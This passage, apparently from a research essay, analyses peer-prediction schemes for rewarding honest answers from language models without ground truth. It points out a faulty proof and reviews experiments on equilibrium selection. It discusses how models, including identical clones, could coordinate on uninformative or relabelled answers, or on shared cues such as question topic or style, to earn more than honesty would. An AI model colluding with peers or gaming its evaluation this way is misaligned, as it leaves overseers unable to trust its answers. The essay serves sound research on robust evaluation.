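The puzzle about the rolling circles shows how this could affect a model. Suppose a model knows that the answer is 4 and that most other models will say 3. If the expert reads "4" and concludes that the target will probably say 4 too, the model would score higher by lying and submitting 3. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the model's answer is all the private information it has, and that the expert knows how answers are related. Free-form text has an advantage over multiple choice here, because the model can write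 that the answer is 4 and that most people say 3. Miller and colleagues likewise propose asking raters for everything they know that would help predict the next report.

### Dropping the common prior

So far all the agents have shared one prior. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method, since different developers train their models on different data. Their second theorem is meant to remove it. Each participant and each expert now draws its own prior at random from a common pool. According to the theorem, honesty is then an approximate equilibrium if the group is large enough. Intuitively, a lie tailored to particular individuals' beliefs won't work on a large group.

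The theorem needs two limits on how extreme the priors can be. The first, I₀, bounds how far one participant's answer can shift the log-probability of another's. The second, L₀, bounds how far two agents can differ in the log-probability they give to the same answer. If there are |A| possible answers, the theorem requires both the number of participants and the number of experts to be at least

16 (I₀ + L₀) / ε × log [ (I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ ].

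Honesty is then supposed to be an ε-equilibrium with probability 1 − δ, where the chance comes from the random draw of priors.

The paper doesn't estimate I₀ or L₀, so the values used here are only illustrative: I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with natural logarithms. For a multiple-choice question with four options, the bound is then about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text, Qiu and colleagues suggest treating every string of fewer than 1,024 ASCII characters as a possible answer. That gives roughly 128 to the power of 1,023 answers and raises the bound to about 1.6 million participants and as many experts. Since 1,024 characters is less than 200 words, the longer answers in the experiments would need several times more.

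These inputs are quite generous. Qiu and colleagues say their assumption would hold if everyone always gave each of four options a probability of at least 1%. If that minimum applies both before and after the expert reads another answer, I₀ and L₀ could each be as high as 4.6, and the bound becomes about 7,500. Free text can't have such a minimum because there are far too many possible strings for each to have a probability of 1%. Two models whose log-probabilities differ by just 0.1 per token would differ by 50 over a text of 500 tokens, so L₀ would have to be at least 50.

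The bound is sufficient rather than necessary, so smaller groups might also work. But it doesn't guarantee anything for an evaluation with a handful of participants, such as the main training experiment, which had four participants and one expert.

The proof also has problems. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. Sample sizes derived from this inequality normally grow with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error requires four times the sample. The proof refers to a 1/ε² term in the theorem, but the theorem has 1/ε. Replacing ε with ε² in the formula raises the illustrative figures to about 18,000 for four options and 16 million for short texts. The published figures are therefore probably too low by a factor of about ten, even if the rest of the argument is correct.

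A more serious error, at step 19, makes the proof fail as written. The theorem concerns a variant of the algorithm that averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm. Step 19 replaces this average with a geometric mean, the number whose logarithm is the average of the logarithms. Suppose half the experts give an answer a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3, and adding experts does not close the gap. The geometric means of the possible answers also need not add up to 1. If there are only two answers in this example, each has a geometric mean of 0.3, for a total of 0.6. A later step relies on the Kullback-Leibler divergence never being negative, which is guaranteed only for probabilities that add up to 1.

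One might hope to repair the proof and keep the theorem, but a participant's own prior stands in the way. More experts make the average forecast more stable, and more participants supply more targets, but neither changes what a given participant believes. Suppose 60% of priors in the pool imply that participant 1 agrees with any other participant 80% of the time, and 40% imply that it agrees only 20% of the time. There are two possible answers, equally likely under both kinds of prior. After reading participant 1's answer, the experts on average give a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 to the same answer from the target. If participant 1 itself holds the less common prior, it expects the target to disagree with it. It expects to earn

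0.2 × ln (0.56 / 0.5) + 0.8 × ln (0.44 / 0.5) ≈ −0.08

for its honest answer and

0.8 × ln (0.56 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln (0.44 / 0.5) ≈ +0.07

for the opposite one.

The lie gains about 0.145 however many participants and experts there are. This example satisfies the theorem's assumptions, with I₀ and L₀ both below 1, and participant 1 has the less common prior 40% of the time. Yet under the theorem, with about 1,470 participants and experts, there should be at most a 5% chance that any lie gains more than 0.1. So if participants judge their prospects by their own priors, the theorem is false as stated.

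Qiu and colleagues describe the equilibrium as "ex ante", which might mean that participants choose their strategies before learning their own priors. The example wouldn't refute that version of the theorem. But a model already has its prior when someone asks it a question, so that version wouldn't solve the problem the theorem was meant to solve. Miller and colleagues described this problem in 2004. A rater who disagrees with the forecasts that the centre attaches to her reports may misreport to get a forecast closer to her own.

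### Asking before and after

Their suggested solution was to let raters report their priors as well as their signals. Witkowski and Parkes showed that this doesn't make honesty strictly better than lying if a rater reports both at once. Suppose a buyer estimates a 59% chance that any other buyer will be happy with a camera, then lowers the estimate to 34% when her own camera disappoints her. If she truthfully reports her prior and her bad experience, the centre scores her on a forecast of 34%. She could instead claim a much more pessimistic prior and a good experience, which can also lead to a forecast of 34% and so earn the same score.

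More generally, according to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), Frongillo and Witkowski proved in 2017 that a designer with only one question can elicit signals if and only if the agents' forecasts fit into a *power diagram*. A power diagram divides the space of possible forecasts into regions with straight boundaries, here one region for each signal. If a forecast of 34% can follow from a bad experience for one buyer and a good one for another, no such division exists.

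Witkowski and Parkes get around the difficulty by asking the buyer to report the chance that another buyer will be happy, first before she receives the camera and again after she has used it. The centre infers that her experience was good if her estimate rises and bad if it falls. It then uses a strictly proper rule to score both of her estimates against the other buyer's experience, which it infers in the same way. She can't influence that buyer's inferred experience, and her own doesn't affect her payment, so she loses by misstating either estimate, provided the other buyer is honest. The two buyers can have quite different priors, and neither needs to know anything about the other's beyond some mild conditions.

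In a second version, the buyer gives an estimate beforehand and then reports whether her experience was good or bad. The centre moves her estimate up or down by a fixed amount and scores the result. To choose that amount, the centre needs a lower bound on how much buyers' expectations of each other differ after a good experience rather than a bad one. The first version doesn't require this bound.

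Both versions work only for signals with two possible values, because the direction of a change can't identify one of four options or a 500-word answer. They also require the agent to make a forecast before it has its signal. When the signal comes from a document, an evaluator can ask the model for a forecast before showing it the document, much as Witkowski and Parkes suggest asking reviewers after they read the abstract and again after they read the full paper. This isn't possible when the model learned the answer in training, because it already has its signal when the evaluation begins.

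## Other equilibria, and why agents might choose the honest one

A rater who lies while the others are honest expects to earn less, but raters who all change their answers together may earn more. If every rater submits h whatever she experienced, no report is a surprise, and each earns more than if they had all been honest. An evaluator therefore needs a reason to expect agents to play the honest equilibrium rather than a more profitable one.

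### Several equilibria in one game

Under Miller and colleagues' original logarithmic payments, a rater's best report depends on x, the probability that her peer will submit h. She does equally well with either report when

x ln 0.712 + (1 − x) ln 0.288 = x ln 0.536 + (1 − x) ln 0.464,

which happens at x ≈ 0.63. Above that she should submit h, and below it l.

If the peer is honest, x is 0.71 after a good experience and 0.54 after a bad one, so the rater does best to be honest too. If the peer always submits h, x is 1, and she does best to submit h even after a bad experience. If the peer always submits l, x is 0, and she does best to submit l even after a good experience. Honesty, always submitting h, and always submitting l are therefore all strict equilibria. There is also a weak equilibrium in which every rater ignores her experience and submits h with probability 0.63.

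| What all the raters do | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Always submit h | −0.34 |
| Report honestly | −0.63 |
| Submit h with probability 0.63, whatever they saw | −0.68 |
| Always submit l | −0.77 |

An equilibrium is *uninformative* if the reports don't depend on the signals, as in every row except honesty. Honest raters earn 0.29 less per report than raters who always submit h, which is more than four times the 0.066 that a lone liar loses on average. Multiplying the payments by a constant deters lone liars but widens this gap in the same proportion.

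Uninformative equilibria can pay more than honesty under other scoring rules as well as the logarithmic one. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings for two agents who answer one question with two possible signals. In that setting, every scheme that collects only the agents' signals and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

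### What people did when paid this way

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested how people behave in such a game. Nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played it as a story about Halloween. A group of children visits a house, which is equally likely to be of type A or type B. Each child secretly receives one sweet, either an M&M or a gummy bear. The chance of an M&M is 20% at an A house and 70% at a B house. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays each child based on everyone's claims. The instructions stressed that players could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check.

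Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each player received a dollar plus a bonus of $0.10 to $1.50, equal to their average reward per round. A single claim doesn't reveal a player's strategy, since someone who gets an M&M and says so may be honest or may always say M&M. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to infer strategies from the whole sequence of sweets and claims. A simpler count gave almost the same results.

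They tried four payment rules.

| Game | Honesty pays | Everyone making the same claim pays | Groups that settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Groups that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (three players) | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% on M&M's, a few on gummy bears | 5% at most |
| 2 (three players) | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears, some on M&M's | Under 4% |
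| 3 (four players) | $0.90 | Not an equilibrium | Under 5% on fixed claims, about 11% on random ones | None |
| 4 (four players) | $0.50 | $0.15 for either | Under 2% | None |

In game 1, only 8% of groups began with everyone claiming M&M's, so most of the groups that ended that way had learned to do it during play. Game 2 paid the same whether everyone claimed M&M's or everyone claimed gummy bears, which the researchers hoped would make it harder to coordinate. Players mostly settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet, and said in the exit survey that they had done so deliberately.

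Game 4 is the closest test of whether people choose honesty when it pays better. Players earned the most when they agreed with most, but not all, of the others, so unanimous groups earned very little. This rule stopped groups from settling on unanimity, but none settled on honesty either. Players averaged $0.57 a round, slightly more than the $0.50 they could have expected from honesty. In game 3 they averaged $0.87, slightly less than honesty would have paid.

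In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategy. The comparison is confounded, because these players also had no partners to coordinate with. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) adds that nobody had told the players in the other games that honesty was an equilibrium. Someone running a real survey would have good reason to tell respondents this.

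Other experiments were more encouraging. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often when the researchers used Prelec's method as an incentive. Shnayder and colleagues mention a study in which uninformative equilibria didn't appear to be a problem, and note that the many possible signals made it harder for participants to coordinate. Free-text answers allow far more possibilities, which may help an evaluator of language models.

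### Two things a payment rule cannot do

*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) shows that almost every payment rule has an uninformative equilibrium. Suppose the agents choose their reports without seeing their signals. If there are finitely many possible reports, Nash's theorem guarantees that this simpler game has an equilibrium, though the agents may have to randomise. If the agents then see their signals but the others ignore theirs, an agent's own signal doesn't help her predict their reports. Her best strategy without the signal is still best with it, so the equilibrium of the simpler game is an uninformative equilibrium of the original one.

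In their earlier paper, Waggoner and Chen extend the result to some infinite sets of reports, provided payments vary continuously with the reports. The uninformative equilibrium may still pay poorly or be hard to find. In game 3 of the Halloween experiment, for example, players had to split into a majority and a lone dissenter or randomise, and few groups managed either.

Agents can also misreport without losing any information. In a *relabelling equilibrium*, also called a permutation equilibrium, they all swap the answers in the same way, so every agent who saw h reports l and every agent who saw l reports h. None of the reports are honest, but they predict each other as well as honest reports would.

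A centre that knows the prior can sometimes prevent this. With the original payments, a rater whose peers all swap puts the probability that a peer submits h at 0.29 if she saw h and 0.46 if she saw l. Both are below the 0.63 threshold for submitting h, so she should submit l whatever she saw, and the swap is not an equilibrium.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that a scheme that doesn't know the prior cannot always pay more for honesty than for a relabelling. For example, raters might report honestly in a world where 65% of experiences are good, or swap "good" and "bad" in their reports in a world where 65% are bad. The scheme receives the same mix of reports in both cases, so it must make the same payments. If honesty pays more than swapping in the first world, it must therefore pay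 less than swapping in the second.

Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky for the agents because it takes extreme coordination. It also takes as much work as honesty, since each agent still has to find out its signal before disguising it. An evaluator could detect a consistent swap by checking a few questions with known answers, but without any checks would take every answer to mean its opposite. A language model acting as the expert has some information about the prior, because it has learned in training what "yes" and "no" usually mean. This may reduce the reward for swapping in practice, but no theorem guarantees it.

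### Paying for information

Although a designer can't get rid of every dishonest equilibrium, it is possible to stop most of them from paying as well as honesty. The approach in Kong and Schoenebeck's information-theoretic framework is to pay each agent for the *mutual information* between her report and a peer's, which is

Σ P(x, y) × log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ],

summed over all pairs of reports x and y. This is the average amount by which learning one report raises the log-probability of the other. It is also what a source earns on average under Qiu and colleagues' formula if the expert forecasts correctly. For two honest product raters it comes to 0.015.

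Now suppose that a rater who had a bad experience tosses a coin and submits h if it lands heads.

| What the two raters do | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.0152 |
| One tosses the coin, the other is honest | 0.0059 |
| Both toss coins | 0.0023 |
| At least one always submits the same report | 0 |

The fall in mutual information is an instance of the *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem in information theory. The rater makes her garbled report from her signal and a coin toss unrelated to her peer. Anyone who knew her signal could toss their own coin and produce an equally informative report, so the garbled report can't contain any information about the peer that the signal didn't already contain. Mutual information is symmetric, so the peer can't raise it by garbling either. Swapping the names of the answers leaves it unchanged because a swap can be undone.

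This also explains why honesty did so badly under the original payments. The honest average of −0.63 is the mutual information, 0.015, minus a penalty of 0.647 for how unpredictable the peer's report is. Raters who always submit h lose the 0.015 but avoid much of the penalty. Qiu and colleagues cancel the penalty by subtracting the score of the expert's first forecast.

Schoenebeck and Yu note that honesty remains an equilibrium of their source-payment scheme under any strictly proper scoring rule, but that changing the rule may mean honesty no longer gives the highest total pay. Under most other rules, a target who garbles its answer can increase the measure of information that determines the source's pay.

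Dasgupta and Ghosh found a different way to keep constant answers from scoring points, and Shnayder and colleagues build on it. Each agent answers several similar questions. It gains a point if it agrees with a peer on a shared question, and loses a point if its answer to one question matches the peer's answer to an unrelated one. Honest product raters agree 62.5% of the time about the same product and 54.5% of the time about different products, so they average 0.08 points. Raters who always submit h gain a point and lose a point every time, so they always score zero.

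### The expert has to notice

The argument from mutual information assumes that the expert knows the participants' actual strategies. Qiu and colleagues state in their proof that, at equilibrium, the expert interprets each answer in light of those strategies. If all the participants always submit l, the expert predicts l with certainty both before and after reading the source's answer, and every score is zero.

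If the expert keeps forecasting as if everyone were honest, two raters who always submit l each receive a reward of 0.28, and two who always submit h each receive 0.09, while honest raters average 0.015. Uninformative answers are then rewarded more than honest ones, and neither rater can gain by switching alone. The proof excludes this case because the expert isn't playing its best response. But the expert in the main training experiment received no reward, so it had no incentive to find that response.

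The three past questions in the expert's prompt may help. If Bob gave the same answer to all three, the expert model will probably predict that answer a fourth time, and Alice will get little credit for predicting it. If the participants instead repeat the most popular misconception on each topic, that pattern would be much harder to infer from three examples.

Participants might also coordinate on something the evaluator never meant to ask about, a possibility that Shnayder and colleagues take from work by Gao and others. Suppose both raters can see a serial number on the product and submit h if it is even. Each report then determines the other. If the expert doesn't know about the numbers, the mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, about 45 times what honesty yields. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out because it covers only reports based on the signals the evaluator had in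 mind. Language models might coordinate in the same way on a shared habit of style or formatting.

### How much each guarantee rules out

Researchers use several terms for the claim that honesty earns agents the highest reward. Each term requires honesty to be an equilibrium, but the terms differ in which alternatives honesty must outscore.

| Guarantee | What it rules out | What it still allows |
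|---|---|---|
| Focal, as Kong and colleagues define it | Any other equilibrium that pays an agent as much as honesty | Other equilibria that pay less |
| Strongly truthful | Any other equilibrium that pays as much in total, apart from relabellings | Relabellings that pay the same as honesty |
| Informed-truthful | Anything that pays more than honesty, and anything that pays as much while an agent ignores its signal | Lies that use the signal and pay the same as honesty |

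In Kong and Schoenebeck's framework, "focal" refers to the agents' total pay and "strongly focal" to each agent's pay, though these terms are not quite standard. The difference matters when agents have different roles, because one of them may prefer another equilibrium even when the total is high.

A scheme designed without knowledge of the prior can't always make relabellings pay less than honesty, so only a scheme designed with some knowledge of the prior can be focal in the sense used in the table. Kong and colleagues show how to make a scheme focal when there are two possible signals, by choosing the scoring rule carefully and using the reports of all the other agents.

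Strong truthfulness can also fail when two signals carry the same information about an agent's peers. Kong and Schoenebeck give an example with three signals, in which the first two always occur among the peers in the ratio of one to two, whatever the agent has seen. An agent who reports both as the first loses no information about its peers, so this lie scores as well as honesty.

The extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme to more than two answers is strongly truthful if receiving one signal makes every other signal less likely for a peer. Shnayder and colleagues found that students' grades for each other's work on a large online course platform didn't meet this condition. A student who thinks an essay deserves 2 out of 3 may well consider a peer's 3 more likely than before. Informed truthfulness is a weaker requirement and easier to achieve, but it still rewards agents for doing the work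 of forming an opinion rather than always giving the same answer.

### Who earns most from honesty

In the second half of their first theorem, Qiu and colleagues state that the honest equilibrium has the highest expected payoff among all equilibria "for any agent". Their proof applies the data-processing inequality to the source's answer and then to the target's. This establishes the claim for participants, if the experts respond correctly to whatever the participants do. It also comes close to showing that the scheme is informed-truthful for them, because a participant that ignores its signal earns zero, and honesty earns more than zero if its signal is related to anyone else's.

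Qiu and colleagues also count the experts as agents, but they don't calculate the experts' payments in their proof. An expert's payment is the sum of the logarithms of two probabilities, so it can't exceed zero. It reaches zero only if the expert was certain of the target's answer both times and was right. The surest way to achieve this is for all participants to give the same answer every time. If the product raters are honest instead, the expert's expected payment is −0.65 for its first forecast and −0.63 for its second.

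| Expected payment in one round | Honest answers | The same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −1.28 | 0 |
| Source, under Qiu and colleagues' formula | +0.015 | 0 |
| Total | −1.26 | 0 |
| Source, under Schoenebeck and Yu's formula | +1.31 | 0 |
| Total with that source payment | +0.03 | 0 |

The theorem is therefore false for experts. With one source and one expert, it is also false for the pair, who together lose 1.26 by playing the honest equilibrium.

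Schoenebeck and Yu avoided the problem with the total. If L is the score of the expert's first forecast and L⁺ is the score of its second, their Mechanism 1 pays the expert L + L⁺, the target nothing and the source L⁺ − 3L. The payments add up to 2(L⁺ − L), and their slides confirm that the expected total is twice the mutual information. (The article's text gives the total as the mutual information, but its formula gives twice that.) In the original scheme the expert also has a signal, so the relevant quantity is what the source's report adds to what the expert already knows. Garbling can't increase the total whether or not the expert has a signal. The expert is paid less when answers are unpredictable, and the factor of 3 cancels that effect in the total.

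Qiu and colleagues say in their appendix that they dropped the 3 and gave up "the welfare dominance property", the guarantee about total payoff, to get a more stable evaluation score. This makes sense for ranking models. The 3 would add a term, −2L, to every source's score, and that term depends only on how surprising the target's answer was. In the product example it adds 0.86 when the target submits h and 2.10 when it submits l, while the scores themselves range from −0.19 to +0.28. For answers hundreds of words long, the extra term would be far larger than the rest of the score. However, they don't connect the change to the words "for any agent" in the theorem when they discuss it in the appendix.

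Putting the 3 back would not make the theorem true, because it changes only what the source receives. The expert would still earn −1.28 under honesty and 0 under constant answers. Schoenebeck and Yu can make honesty the symmetric equilibrium with the highest payoff for each individual by having everyone take all three roles and assuming that the prior is symmetric across agents. Qiu and colleagues instead keep experts and participants separate because they want to use weak models to evaluate strong ones.

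Even the guarantee about the total score would need a different coefficient in their setting. The theorem divides each participant's score by nm and each expert's by n², where n is the number of participants and m the number of experts. For the total to be proportional to the mutual information, the coefficient would have to be 1 + 2m/n. This equals 3 when there are as many experts as participants, but 1.5 in the main training experiment, which has four participants and one expert.

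This did not affect the experiments, whose experts were unpaid, but it could matter to a developer who trained one model to play both roles and rewarded it for their combined score. Such a model would get a higher reward by always giving the same answer than by being honest.

### Why agents may not play the best-paid equilibrium

If agents could choose an equilibrium together, they would have good reason to choose the one that gives each of them the highest payoff. But each agent chooses alone, and its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, distinguish two ways an equilibrium can be the more natural choice. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets a higher payoff in it. In a symmetric game with two players and two strategies, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if its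 strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to use either one.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance can point in opposite directions. Under Miller and colleagues' payments, honesty payoff-dominates always submitting l, with an expected payoff of −0.63 against −0.77. But suppose a rater has had a good experience and thinks her peer is equally likely to be honest or to submit l regardless. She puts the chance of the peer submitting h at 0.36, well below the 0.63 needed to make submitting h her better choice, so she should submit l. She would have to be 88% sure of her peer's honesty before honesty became the better choice for her. Always submitting l therefore risk-dominates honesty. Always submitting h dominates honesty in both senses.

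Experiments show that this kind of caution can lead people to the worse equilibrium. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of about 15 students each chose a number from 1 to 7. A student's pay rose with the lowest number anyone in the group chose and fell with the student's own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 a round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. Both were equilibria, but a single low choice cut the pay of everyone who had chosen 7. Within a few rounds, the lowest choice in every group had fallen to 1. When students played repeatedly with just one partner, most pairs reached the better equilibrium, with both choosing 7.

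Participants have more reason to be honest when the scheme pays for mutual information and the expert understands how each participant behaves. If the target always gives the same answer, the source scores zero whatever it says, so it loses nothing by being honest. If the target is honest, the source gains 0.015 by being honest too. Honesty is therefore at least as good as a constant answer, and a participant can choose it without being confident about the others. The gain is small, though, and the evaluator would have to scale up the payments if forming an honest opinion took real effort. If the expert instead forecasts as though everyone were honest, always submitting l pays more than honesty and risk-dominates it.

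Honesty may also be the obvious choice for reasons unrelated to pay. Miller and colleagues expected people to settle on it because they have few chances to communicate and many prefer not to lie. Waggoner and Chen similarly argue that, in schemes where honesty is an equilibrium, an honest answer is the natural response to a question. Someone who wants to give a constant answer has to guess which one the others will choose.

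That protection may be weaker for language models. Qiu and colleagues used four clones of one model as participants in their main training experiment, and identical copies may well settle on the same dishonest answer without communicating. Whether models reach such an equilibrium in training depends on how they learn. A scheme that made honesty each participant's best strategy, whatever the others did, would avoid the problem.

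One remedy that Waggoner and Chen list is to add some participants known to be honest. Under the original payments, if the other participants always submit h, a rater who had a bad experience does better by being honest only when more than 80% of her possible reference raters are honest. Waggoner and Chen also suggest checking a small share of the answers against the facts, which requires some questions that the evaluator can answer.

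## Whether honesty can be best whatever the others do

In most of the schemes described so far, an agent's reason to be honest depends on what it expects the others to do. The agent would not need to predict their behavior if honesty were a *dominant strategy*, meaning a best response to every strategy the others might use.

A flat fee passes this test too, so definitions of *dominant truthfulness* add that honesty must sometimes be strictly better. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) requires honesty to be strictly better than every strategy except a relabelling whenever at least one suitably informed peer is honest. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) has a weaker requirement. When the others are honest, honesty must be strictly better only than strategies that ignore the signal,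 so some lies that use the signal may earn as much as honesty.

### Paying by determinant

Kong's scheme needs at least two agents and several similar multiple-choice questions. Suppose two language models judge whether answers are correct, and submit yes or no for each of four answers. The operator then works out their payment in four steps:

1. Split the four tasks into two batches of two.
2. For each batch, count the joint reports in a table, with one agent's reports as rows and the other's as columns.
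3. Compute each table's determinant, which is the number of tasks where both submitted yes times the number where both submitted no, minus the product of the two counts of disagreements.
4. Pay each agent the product of the two determinants.

If both agents submit yes on one task and no on the other, the batch has this table:

| | Agent 2 submits yes | Agent 2 submits no |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 submits yes | 1 | 0 |
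| Agent 1 submits no | 0 | 1 |

Its determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. If the agents disagree on both tasks, in opposite directions, the determinant is −1. Every other combination gives 0.

Suppose that on each task both signals are yes with probability 0.4, both are no with probability 0.4, and each of the two possible disagreements occurs with probability 0.1. If both agents are honest, a batch's determinant is 1 with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 and −1 with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, so it averages 0.30. The batches are independent, so the expected payment is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09.

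To see the effect of lying, let d be the probability that an agent submits yes when its signal is yes, minus the probability that it submits yes when its signal is no. An honest agent has d = 1. An agent that flips a fifth of its reports at random has d = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, one that always flips has d = −1, and one that ignores its signal has d = 0. The expected payment is

0.09 × d₁² × d₂².

| Agent's strategy | Peer is honest | Peer flips a fifth | Peer always flips | Peer ignores its signal |
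|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.090 | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Flips a fifth | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Always flips | 0.090 | 0.032 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Ignores its signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The peer's strategy affects the agent's payment only through d₂², which is never negative. A dishonest peer can shrink the payment but cannot change which strategy earns the most, so honesty is dominant.

This is also why Kong multiplies two determinants. A peer that always flips its reports changes the average determinant from 0.30 to −0.30. If the operator paid a single determinant, an agent with such a peer would do better to flip its own reports too, but the two minus signs cancel in the product.

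The argument extends to questions with more options. Kong writes each strategy as a matrix of probabilities, and the determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants. The determinant of a strategy's matrix is at most 1 in absolute value, and reaches 1 only for honesty and the other relabellings. Questions with C options require at least 2C tasks.

The operator needs neither an expert nor a prior. The agents may hold different priors, provided they all believe the tasks are alike, so the scheme avoids the common-prior problem that Qiu and colleagues' second theorem did not solve. Earlier schemes that rewarded ordinary mutual information could also make honesty dominant, but they needed infinitely many tasks to estimate how the reports were related. The determinant is a polynomial in the probabilities, so the operator can estimate it without bias from a small, fixed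 number of tasks.

Kong also proves that the determinant payment is informed-truthful, so no set of strategies pays anyone more than universal honesty. Dominance alone would not guarantee this. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players do worse by using their dominant strategies than if neither did.

### When a lie costs nothing

If the peer ignores its signal, the agent's expected score is zero whatever it does. Honesty is then only weakly dominant, and models that all submit "yes" every time are still in equilibrium. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, call this inevitable because uninformative peers give the operator nothing to compare a report with. Kong adds that no scheme can reward effort when nobody else makes any, so models that save computation by not forming an opinion could remain in such an equilibrium.

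An agent's payment is a sum over its peers, so a single honest, informed peer is enough to make honesty strictly better than any other strategy except a relabelling. But under Miller and colleagues' original payments, a rater could need most of her peers to be honest for honesty to be her best strategy.

A model that reverses every verdict earns as much as an honest one, even if it does so alone, so honesty is not a strict equilibrium. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* shows that no payment rule can fix this unless the operator knows more. Suppose the operator doesn't know whether the agents' signals usually agree or usually disagree. An agent that reverses its verdicts in the first case produces the same pattern of reports as an honest agent in the second, so the operator must pay both the same. An operator who knows that the signals usually agree can at least notice when one agent's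 determinants with its peers tend to be negative.

Offering more than two options can remove the incentive for honesty under Kong's payments. Kong calls two agents *informative peers* only if the table of their joint signal probabilities has a non-zero determinant. With two options, any correlation is enough. The earlier reviewers, who grade a good or bad paper as reject, neutral or accept, fail this condition. A neutral reviewer's forecast of a peer's grade is exactly the average of the forecasts after reject and accept, which makes the determinant zero. Every strategy then has an expected payment of zero, although logarithmic payments made honesty a strict equilibrium in the same example. The determinant is also zero whenever there are three or more grades and the agents' signals are related only through whether the answer is correct.

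The payments are also very noisy. In the example with four tasks, two honest agents receive zero in 88% of rounds. With four equally common options and eight tasks, even two agents who always agree earn something in fewer than 1% of rounds, because they are paid only when every option appears in each batch. More tasks reduce the noise, but a free-text answer has too many possible values for any such table, so the scheme suits short verdicts rather than the long answers that Qiu and colleagues scored.

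In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) tested several schemes on simulated and real peer grading. They found that the strength of a scheme's formal guarantee only roughly predicted how well the scheme resisted strategic reports.

### The same strategy on every task

Kong's proof assumes that every task has the same joint distribution of signals, that signals on different tasks are independent, and that each agent uses one strategy throughout. Reports on different tasks are therefore independent too. Agents also cannot communicate, so an agent's report contains no information about its peers beyond what its own signal provides.

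*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* proves that, for schemes that pay for each report separately, assuming a single strategy does not affect whether honesty can be a strict equilibrium. The result does not cover the determinant payment, because that payment combines reports on several tasks. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, examines what happens when agents see a whole batch of tasks before they answer, as a student grading essays might do to avoid failing everyone.

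Honesty is still an equilibrium, because it remains a best response when each peer uses the same strategy on every task, even compared with strategies that base each report on all the agent's signals. Suppose an agent's signals are yes on both tasks in a batch, and it considers changing one report to no. It has no reason to think its peer is more likely to report no on that task than on the other, so the expected determinant is zero either way.

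But the same argument means that some lies don't lower an agent's expected payment. If an agent gets the same signal on every task in either batch, its expected payment is zero whatever it submits. When yes and no are equally likely and the tasks are split evenly between the batches, this happens in 75% of rounds with four tasks and 23% of rounds with eight. With three or more options, an agent can also relabel the answers differently in the two batches without lowering its expected payment, for example by being honest in one and rotating three labels in the other.

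If the peers may vary their strategies, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Frongillo considers a peer that submits yes, no, yes, no regardless of its signals. An honest agent expects to earn zero, while an agent that submits the same sequence earns 1 every time. If both agents submit this sequence, each earns about 11 times the 0.09 they would earn by being honest in the example above, so the scheme is no longer informed-truthful either.

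Kong's remedy is to give each agent the tasks in its own random order, so that "yes on the first task" means a different task for each agent. This makes coordination hard if agents can tell tasks apart only by their position, but language models can also tell them apart by reading the questions. Two models could both submit yes for every question about chemistry and no for every other question. If half the questions are about chemistry, each model earns 0.25 in expectation without assessing any answers. The product raters discussed earlier, who reported on serial numbers, exploited the same weakness.

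### Verdicts near the borderline

The theorem assumes that a yes or no is everything an agent knows about a task. A model usually has a degree of confidence instead, so the evaluator has to set a threshold for how confident the model should be before it submits yes. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that the evaluator then has little control over the threshold the model ends up using.

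In one of their models, an agent's impression of a task is the sum of a shared component and the agent's own noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Suppose the evaluator sets a high standard, which 24% of impressions meet, and the peers apply it. If an agent's impression only just meets the standard, the chance that a peer submits yes is 34% instead of the usual 24%. Under the determinant payment, an agent does best to submit yes whenever its impression puts that chance above 24%, so it should lower its own cut-off until it submits yes 42% of the time.

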